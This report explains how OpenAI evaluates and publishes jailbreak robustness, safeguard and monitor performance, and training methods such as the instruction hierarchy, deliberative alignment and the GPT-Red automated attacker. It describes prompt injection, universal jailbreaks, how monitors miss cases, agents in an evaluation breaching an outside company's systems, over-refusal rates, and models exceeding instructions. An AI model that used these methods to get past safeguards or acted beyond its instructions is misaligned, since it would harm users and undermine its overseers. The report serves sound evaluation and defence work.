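# How OpenAI reports jailbreak robustness and safeguard effectiveness for its models

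## What OpenAI publishes and what the figures measure

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help in making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. It publishes figures on how reliably they refuse, mostly in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In May 2025 it also began showing some of these figures on a public web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. Most of the published scores for resistance to attack measure the trained model alone, but the product people use also has filters, account checks and access rules. The scores can therefore overstate or understate how well the product resists attack.

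### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal how its detective novels end. The chatbot declines when a reader asks who the murderer is. A reader who gets the name by claiming to be a proofreader checking the last chapter has jailbroken the chatbot.

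OpenAI scores straightforward requests and jailbreaks separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model of September 2026, has one chapter on difficult but straightforward requests and another on jailbreaks. A test of straightforward requests checks whether the model recognises what it should refuse when nobody is trying to trick it. In a jailbreak test, an attacker does try to trick the model, so the result depends on how skilled the attacker is, whether it can adapt to the model's answers, and how many attempts it gets.

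A model can therefore do almost perfectly on plain requests and still fail against a clever attacker. OpenAI reported in the August 2025 GPT-5 system card that its recent models scored close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that it planned to stop publishing that set because the results no longer showed small changes in safety. Those scores cover plain requests, so they don't measure how well GPT-5 resists jailbreaks. A model that refuses everything would withstand every jailbreak but be useless, so OpenAI also measures over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests.

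### The layers of protection

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes in detail the safeguards meant to stop attackers from getting dangerous help. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models released in July 2026: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Astra kept the same basic arrangement of safeguards.

The first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse disallowed requests, including disguised ones. For biology, OpenAI keeps this training separate from the training of its filters, so that a trick that works on the model is less likely to work on the filters too. Astra also has a stricter setting, which OpenAI applies to accounts it considers higher risk. In that setting, the model refuses most "dual-use" cybersecurity work, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

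The next safeguard is a two-tier monitor that scans all conversations. A fast classifier identifies messages about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. For those messages, a second model, called a "safety reasoner", determines where the response falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The monitor is stricter than the model's own training. For instance, it can block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus even where the model would have given it. On a deliberately hard set of test cases for GPT-5.6, the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. It doesn't cover other subjects, so a jailbreak that draws out hateful text would have to be caught by other safeguards, if there are any.

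OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, at first only for Sol and Terra. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces text. An activation classifier detects patterns in them that suggest the model is about to write something harmful. When it finds one, the system pauses the text shown to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise, the text resumes. Each model has its own patterns, so OpenAI must train new classifiers for each one. The classifiers also help sort topics in the first tier of the monitor.

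Account enforcement works more slowly. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, first automatically and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then tighten blocking for that account, restrict access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their customers, which lets OpenAI act against one customer without cutting off the rest.

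Much of the case for this layer depends on attackers needing sustained help from the model. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new trick at every turn has to do a lot of work. For biology, it hypothesizes that a would-be attacker would need repeated, tailored help, and that frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. If that is right, one bad answer matters less than a universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Because a universal jailbreak removes much of this difficulty, OpenAI concentrates its search for attacks there.

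Trusted access, the last layer, loosens restrictions for approved users so that OpenAI can keep them tight for everyone else. Security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for help that the default product withholds. Monitoring continues after approval, and the most dangerous kinds of help stay off limits. In one test for the Astra card, OpenAI asked Astra to build proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders.

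Astra also launched with a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its user's instructions. The monitor addresses misbehaviour by the model, whether or not the user is malicious, and has little to do with jailbreak scores.

### One layer or the whole system

The usual jailbreak evaluations in the system cards run with nearly all of these safeguards off. In both the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI states that it attacks the model directly, without the safeguards used in production, and that the result measures one layer of robustness. The tests of plain disallowed requests also run without system-level safeguards, the protections around the model. Testing this way makes sense because active filters could mask a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI would not learn which part needed work.

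But a failure in such a test does not mean that a ChatGPT user would have received the harmful answer, since a filter might have stopped it. A pass also does not show how well the monitor works, how quickly OpenAI catches a persistent attacker, or whether someone could get in through a trusted account.

Testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing it with its safeguards. In one experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in OpenAI's first round of internal testing. It never succeeded after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that result covers only this one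 attack. Most of the protection came from the blocking, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

Claims about real-world protection usually concern this larger system. OpenAI wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure measures the volume of blocked activity, so it doesn't show what share of attacks get through. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards could obstruct harmless users.

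### System cards and the Preparedness Framework

A system card covers much more than jailbreaks. The GPT-5.6 card also reports on factual errors, health advice, the model's tendency to exceed its instructions, and its skill at dangerous tasks. OpenAI writes the card, including the passages on what outside testers found. For METR, an independent evaluator, OpenAI summarizes the findings and refers readers to METR's own report.

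OpenAI also changes cards after launch, so a figure copied on launch day may no longer match the current version. It published Astra's card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, rewrote parts of the sections on the model's behaviour, and added appendices for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for an agent product.

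OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, makes the safeguards chapter more than a voluntary disclosure. Its second version, dated April 2025, tracks dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

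OpenAI commits not to deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, the company must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity, was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections.

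OpenAI itself decides what counts as "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evidence goes into an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI publishes only a summary because some of the details could help attackers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the decision against all the evidence behind it. The duty also applies only within the three tracked areas, which exclude some of the content OpenAI publishes scores for, such as hateful or sexual content.

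In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), a companion document that relates its practices to new laws in California and the European Union and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised an outside company's systems.

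### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI opened the Hub on 14 May 2025, after complaints about its testing and disclosure. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cited a Financial Times report that evaluators now had days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* mentioned criticism that the company had released some models without technical reports. OpenAI also faced a dispute over o1, an earlier reasoning model, because it had not run certain safety tests on the final version. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, replied that OpenAI had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too small to require new tests. But according to NBC Miami's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*, he conceded that the company had missed a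 chance to explain the difference.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) let readers compare models on four families of tests:

- **Disallowed content.** These are plain harmful requests, in a standard set and a harder one. An autograder, a tool that scores the model's answers automatically, checks that the answer is not unsafe. It also checks that the model helps with harmless requests.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI used StrongREJECT, an academic test of common attacks, and a collection of prompts from human red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's agreement.
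- **Hallucinations.** Two sets of factual questions measure how often the model gets things wrong without access to the web. They have no bearing on jailbreaks.
- **Instruction hierarchy.** The test puts messages of different rank in conflict. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, and the model passes if it follows the highest.

OpenAI said the Hub was meant to report results on an ongoing basis, while system cards described a model at launch. It also hoped to encourage openness across the field. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hub covered only a subset of its safety tests, all for text, and offered a "snapshot" that people should read alongside the system cards and other assessments.

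Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised the objection that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to system cards. The Hub drew on tests already in the cards, so it made comparison easier but did not add an independent check. It also did not commit OpenAI to longer testing or to testing the final version of every model, the issues behind several of the complaints.

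OpenAI promised to update the Hub "periodically" but gave no schedule, and its own pages do not show how often it did so. An independent tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, provides indirect evidence of at least one update. The tutorial was online by February 2026 and lists tests that were missing at launch, including the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations based on real use. OpenAI introduced those benchmarks with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so the Hub must have changed after that. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still included the Hub among the company's transparency measures.

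In 2026 OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to another site, the Deployment Safety Hub, which now hosts the system cards, including older ones such as the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini. The hub's front page, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, says it provides information on how deployed models perform in evaluations, which is close to the purpose of the earlier Safety Evaluations Hub. It lists new cards and addenda but does not mention the earlier hub. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant the Deployment Safety Hub to replace it.

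The cards now serve some of the older hub's purposes. Each new card shows the new model's scores beside those of selected predecessors, usually taken from recent versions of the older models. Those scores can differ from the ones OpenAI published when the older models came out. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and test sets change.

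## Automated test scores and how to read them

### How OpenAI produces a score

To score a model, OpenAI runs it on a set of prompts and has an autograder check each answer against the content policy. The score is the fraction of answers that pass, so a model with 95 passing answers out of 100 scores 0.95.

On the Safety Evaluations Hub, not_unsafe was the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's policies, and not_overrefuse was the share of harmless requests that the model helped with. In the Astra card, OpenAI replaced not_unsafe with a "safe completion" rate, which also covers the actions a model takes with tools. Its cybersecurity tests use a scale from 0, for clearly disallowed behaviour, to 1, for safe behaviour.

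A low score can come from the autograder's mistakes as well as the model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

### From StrongREJECT to harder tests

StrongREJECT, published in 2024, combines forbidden requests with common jailbreaks from the research literature. Many of those jailbreaks rarely work on a modern model, so the model's average score can be high even if a few work nearly every time. For o1, OpenAI used a stricter measure called goodness@0.1, which is how often the model stays safe against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request. If two of 20 jailbreaks work on a request, the model's average score for that request is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 score is zero because only the two that worked are counted.

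In September 2024, o1-preview, the first public version of o1, scored 0.84 on this measure, against 0.22 for the older GPT-4o. By the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI was reporting its StrongREJECT results as ordinary not_unsafe scores. gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, scored above 0.99 in every category. Because not_unsafe is the easier measure, the rise from 0.84 to above 0.99 doesn't show how much more robust the models had become.

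GPT-5.2's results in December 2025 were mixed. The Thinking version scored 0.975, slightly better than its predecessor, but the faster Instant version scored 0.878, down from GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.976. OpenAI attributed the drop to grader errors and a real decline on some requests for illicit help. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the StrongREJECT-based test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts during the conversation.

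Models also scored near the maximum on the standard tests of plain requests, so OpenAI replaced those tests with the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these around real conversations that its existing models were not handling well, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that 7% of ordinary conversations go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on violent wrongdoing, 0.987 on nonviolent wrongdoing and 0.708 on gore.

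Some of these test sets may be small. OpenAI doesn't give their sizes alongside the scores, but every gore score in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards matches a whole number of passes out of 65. If the gore set does contain 65 conversations, GPT-5.5 (0.800) passed only six more than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.708).

### The static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra

For the Astra card, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including OpenAI's automated red-teamer GPT-Red, wrote the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI then measured the share of attacks that each model withstood:

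| Prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

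Chance cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on severe biology prompts. The 95% confidence interval is 7.4% to 13.5% for Sol and 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra. However, these intervals only account for random variation among prompts of this kind, and don't correct for how OpenAI obtained the prompts.

Sol's 10.3% comes from prompts that attackers wrote to get past models like it, so it doesn't mean that Sol helps nine out of ten people who ask for something dangerous in biology. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on these prompts don't represent real traffic. On another set of severe biology prompts, drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time.

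In cybersecurity, which model looks safer depends on the prompts. Astra scores 91.5% on the jailbreaks to Sol's 59.0%, but on conversations based on real cybersecurity use, Sol has the slightly higher safety score, 0.983 to 0.970. *Path to Astra* gives only the jailbreak comparison when describing Astra's improved refusals, saying that Astra "refuses 91.5% of requests" on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations. A reader who missed the word "jailbreak" might conclude that Sol complied with four in ten harmful requests in general.

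The choice of prompts also makes Astra's improvement look larger than it would on a neutral set. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 5% of all jailbreaks. On a test made up entirely of jailbreaks that worked on the first model, that model would score 0% and the second about 95%. OpenAI's test is less extreme, since the older models withstood some of the prompts, but it is biased in the same direction. A fairer comparison would include just as many prompts written to break Astra.

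Still, it is useful to know that attacks aimed at older models rarely work on Astra, because people share and reuse jailbreaks. The result is much weaker evidence of how Astra handles attacks developed against it.

Another objection is that OpenAI trains its models against the same kinds of attackers it uses to test them. A model might then learn to recognize familiar attackers' patterns but still fail against unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI replies that half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, one it had not used to generate training data.

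The table combines the two halves, but its figures still give a worst case for the held-out one. Astra failed on 1.8% of the severe biology prompts. Even if every failure came from the held-out attacker, Astra would have withstood 96.4% of that attacker's prompts. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives at least 83%. So Astra did not simply memorise the attacks it had trained on. But OpenAI chose both sets of attackers, and they may share blind spots that a human attacker would not have.

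### Surviving every attempt

The static test uses the same prompts whatever the model answers. A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, so OpenAI also runs a multiturn test in which attackers derived from its own red-teaming probe the model over several turns and change strategy as they go. OpenAI reports the result as a worst-case defender success rate. The model succeeds over n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

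Scores fall quickly under this rule. Suppose a model has a 98.2% chance of withstanding each attempt, a figure borrowed from Astra's severe biology result. If the attempts were independent, its chance of surviving all of them would be 0.982 multiplied by itself once for each attempt:

- over 10 attempts, 0.982¹⁰ ≈ 83%
- over 100 attempts, 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

With the cybersecurity figure of 91.5%, the chance of surviving even 10 attempts would be about 41%.

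These figures assume for illustration that attempts are independent, but real attempts are unlikely to be. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the figures suggest, while one who keeps repeating a trick that Astra reliably detects will do worse. The 98.2% is also an average over many prompts. If Astra always fails on a few of them and never on the rest, an attacker gains nothing by retrying one of the rest. These calculations show why a high average can coexist with a poor result against a persistent attacker, but they don't predict Astra's score on the multiturn test.

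Grader mistakes add up in the same way. If an autograder wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gave harmful help would still appear to fail in about 39% of series of 100 independent attempts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said that both the model and the grader have to be reliable when many attempts are allowed, so it expected those scores to vary more. It called the card's jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" and said it was still changing the test. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking.

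Astra did better than the earlier models against multiturn attackers. OpenAI considers this promising because the attackers were held out of training and "quite different" from the ones Astra had trained against. This is stronger evidence than the static result in one respect, because the attackers could respond to Astra's answers, which removed any advantage from facing prompts written for older models.

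### The cost of refusing

A model can raise all of these scores by refusing more often. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-6 models, scored 87.5% on the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The biology tests show how the balance between handling severe prompts safely and answering harmless ones has changed. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking answered safely on 96.1% of severe prompts but refused about 30% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cut those unnecessary refusals to 1.1%, but the safety score also fell slightly, to 94.3%. Astra then reached 99.8% on severe prompts while refusing 2.2% of harmless ones, which is twice Sol's rate but far below GPT-5.4's.

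In its broader tests, OpenAI found that Astra was safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A jailbreak score is much easier to interpret alongside a measure of helpfulness on legitimate requests, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a model recognises attacks or just refuses more requests on the whole subject.

### Scores for the monitors

OpenAI scores its misuse monitors separately from the models, using stored test cases rather than live traffic. It reports recall, the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches. For GPT-5.6, it gives recall for checks on the user's prompt, checks on the model's answer, and the two combined. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of dangerous cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the answer, and 94.8% from the two combined. In cybersecurity, the corresponding figures were 74.9%, 79.8%, and 80.6%.

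The second check therefore adds a good deal in biology but very little in cybersecurity, where cases that get past one check mostly seem to get past the other. OpenAI made this test deliberately hard, combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and invented examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. As with the jailbreak tests, the results don't show how often the checks miss cases in everyday traffic.

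Recall also has the same weakness as a refusal score, because a monitor that flagged everything would reach 100%. Readers need to know how often the monitor flags harmless conversations to judge it, but the results for GPT-5.6 list only recall.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates does not give a reliable estimate of how many attacks get past both. If a model lets through 1.8% of attacks and the monitor misses 5.2% of dangerous cases, multiplying gives about one successful attack in a thousand. But the two figures come from different test sets, and the calculation assumes that an attack that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. OpenAI trained the two separately in biology, which should make that assumption more accurate, but the scores don't show by how much.

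### Estimating violations in real traffic

All of these tests use deliberately difficult cases, so OpenAI uses a different method, called deployment simulation, to estimate how often a model will break its rules in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removed the last answer from each conversation, had Sol write a new one, and used an automatic grader to label the result.

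From this, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. It predicted about the same overall violation rate as for GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed by more than chance would readily explain. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and harmful answers on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for making several comparisons, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

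OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and comparing the result with what the model had really done. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. This is reassuring about the simulator, but it does not test whether forecasts made before launch come true afterwards. OpenAI could not fairly test its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime. One of those forecasts, in the GPT-5.5 card, was that 0.056% of turns (56 per 100,000) would break the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental at that point. Because the method changed, this forecast cannot be meaningfully compared with the later estimate for Sol, which is less than a sixth as high.

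The simulated rates leave out the filters around the model, so OpenAI expects fewer violations to reach users. The simulation is good for estimating everyday lapses but poor for measuring resistance to attack. Because the rates depend on what people ask for, and most ChatGPT users never attempt a jailbreak, a model that complied with every skilled attacker could still have a tiny violation rate. The simulation also replaces only the last answer, so it can't show how an attacker would have responded to the new model over a whole conversation.

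### Can outsiders check or compare the scores?

Critics object, largely correctly, that nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce most of these figures. Anyone can download StrongREJECT, but OpenAI has replaced it with tests whose prompts and graders it keeps private. It has good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, the Production Benchmarks draw on users' conversations, and public prompts tend to end up in the training data of later models. But readers still have to take OpenAI's word for how hard the prompts are and how accurate the grader is.

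Scores are also hard to compare over time, and OpenAI warns against comparing them across cards. In the Production Benchmarks, for example, OpenAI reports GPT-5.5's score on violent wrongdoing as 0.979 in that model's own card but 0.940 in the GPT-5.6 card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, which looks like a clear decline from 0.979 but almost no change from 0.940.

Even the scores within one table may not be fully comparable. GPT-5.5's score changed between the two cards in seven of the eight categories, but the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to the third decimal place. OpenAI probably copied the older results instead of running the tests again. The comparison is especially doubtful for hateful content. OpenAI says it merged harassment into this category for the GPT-5.6 card, but the three older models have the same scores they had on hate alone, even though they had done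 much worse on harassment. GPT-5.4's 0.943 and GPT-5.5's 1.000 may therefore come from different tests.

Different versions of a model can also share a name. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT but kept the July versions, under the same names, in its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product. OpenAI ran the safety tests for the August versions at the lowest reasoning setting and the capability tests at the highest, so the two sets of results describe the same models under different conditions.

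OpenAI could answer part of the criticism without publishing any jailbreaks. It could state the number of prompts in each set, how often its graders disagree with human experts, and which scores it copied from earlier cards, and it could report Astra's results on the held-out attacker separately.

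## Experiments on training models to resist attack

A system card can show that one model resists attack better than another, but rarely why, because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. To credit a gain to a training method, researchers need to compare a model trained with it to a similar model trained without it. OpenAI has published a few experiments that come close to this. In the cleanest, from 2024, its researchers taught a model to rank the instructions it receives.

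### The instruction hierarchy

A chatbot reads text from several sources. The developer of an application writes a system message with the rules, the user types a request, and the model may also read web pages or emails through its tools. In early 2024, models often gave all this text the same authority. That left them open to prompt injection, which is text written to override higher-ranking instructions. The injection is direct if the user sends it, and indirect if someone plants it in material the model reads. An email assistant that follows a planted instruction might forward its owner's whole inbox to a stranger.

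*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should agree to speak Spanish when a customer asks, but not to sell a car for a dollar. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one and continue, or refuse if it can't continue without it.

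To create training examples for compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. They placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking instruction.

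The researchers trained an attacker model to produce injections for web pages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and rewarded the attacker when it confused its target. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, a simplification they hoped to refine later.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, on the hierarchy examples together with ordinary training data. For a baseline, they fine-tuned the same model similarly on the ordinary data alone. The two models did about equally well on tests of general ability, so the hierarchy examples probably caused any difference in robustness.

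The trained model did better on all the main attack tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than a browser. Each figure is the largest gain on any one test, so the typical gain was smaller. The researchers also tried describing the ranking in the system message instead of training the model to follow it, which worked much less well.

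The training also made the model refuse or ignore some legitimate requests. It followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the baseline on most tests, but did worse on innocent questions about its system message and on harmless requests that included jailbreak text. The researchers designed these last two tests to be difficult and did not expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use.

The second of these failures suggests that the model learned more than the ranking. In the jailbreak tests, the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest rank, so following the ranking would not have led the model to ignore it. The model may have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack. That would explain both its better resistance to jailbreaks and its extra refusals of harmless requests that resembled them.

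For o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI added developer messages to the hierarchy, between system and user messages, because outside developers could now attach their own message to every prompt. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported a test in which the model acts as a maths tutor and a user tries to trick it into giving away the answer. With the rule in the system message, o1 withheld the answer 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. The gains were smaller when messages simply conflicted, with o1 scoring between 0.78 and 0.80 and GPT-4o between 0.68 and 0.74. On one test, protecting a phrase against attacks in the developer message, o1 scored 0.70, worse than GPT-4o's 0.82. Because o1 and GPT-4o are quite different models, these comparisons are weaker evidence for the method than the GPT-3.5 experiment.

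### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI also trained o1 with a method it described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues. In earlier methods, developers used safety policies to decide which answers to reward, and the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The training has four steps:

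1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. Such a model writes out a chain of thought, its working, before it answers.
2. OpenAI gives this model a set of prompts, each with the relevant safety policy attached. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. The model can no longer read the policy, so it has to learn to recall it.
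4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's answers with the policy in view, and the model learns to use its reasoning more effectively.

In one OpenAI example, a user disguises a request for help evading the police. o1 works out what the request means, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on illicit behaviour, and refuses.

No human has to write the reasoning or the answers. Guan and colleagues (2024) argued that this matters more as models improve, because fewer people are qualified to label their answers. But the judge's mistakes can pass into the model being trained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, worried that having models judge models could entrench and enlarge any initial error. Human evaluation after training would catch some of these errors, but only those that people can recognise.

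OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests at once. One was StrongREJECT, scored on the most effective jailbreaks. The other was XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The o1 models offered a better combination of resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions than the others. The o1 card gives scores for several related tests, in which higher is better:

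| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Toxic conversations from real use: safe answers | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.940 |

o1 beat GPT-4o on all three, but it did slightly worse than its own preview version on two. On prompts that combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, double GPT-4o's 48%, while its safety score slipped from 0.99 to 0.96.

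These gains can't all be attributed to deliberative alignment. o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning itself or from other changes in training. Ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, are better evidence. Guan and colleagues concluded from theirs that fine-tuning on the policy-based reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines it.

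Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for enforcing a content policy, but pointed out that the jailbreaks in the tests were essentially designed against models without it. New attacks aimed at o1's reasoning were to be expected, and o1's scores couldn't show how well it would resist them.

### Safe completions

Until then, OpenAI had mostly trained models to answer or refuse a request based on its apparent purpose. This was brittle, because a model could answer one wording of a question and refuse another that asked for the same information. It also worked poorly for dual-use subjects, where a general explanation may be harmless even if detailed instructions are not.

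With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved to safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request is. The model is trained to help as far as the safety policy allows. Someone who asks about a type of software flaw might get an explanation and advice on fixing it, but no working exploit. A false cover story should help an attacker less, because the same limits apply to the answer whoever is asking. The change also makes scoring harder, because a grader now has to judge whether a partly helpful answer contains too much detail instead of just spotting a flat refusal.

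### An attacker trained by self-play

The attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained in 2024 was a small part of their project, but OpenAI has since made such attackers central to its work on prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the agent that operates its Atlas web browser. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls its training the largest documented LLM safety training run.

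GPT-Red sends an attack, sees how the target responds, and tries again. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI trained this attacker by self-play, in which it competed against a varied group of defender models and both sides learned at the same time. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so a defender could not win just by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

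OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on. In a copy of an existing prompt-injection challenge, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts made by GPT-Red or the humans, so some of the gap may be due to GPT-Red making more attempts.

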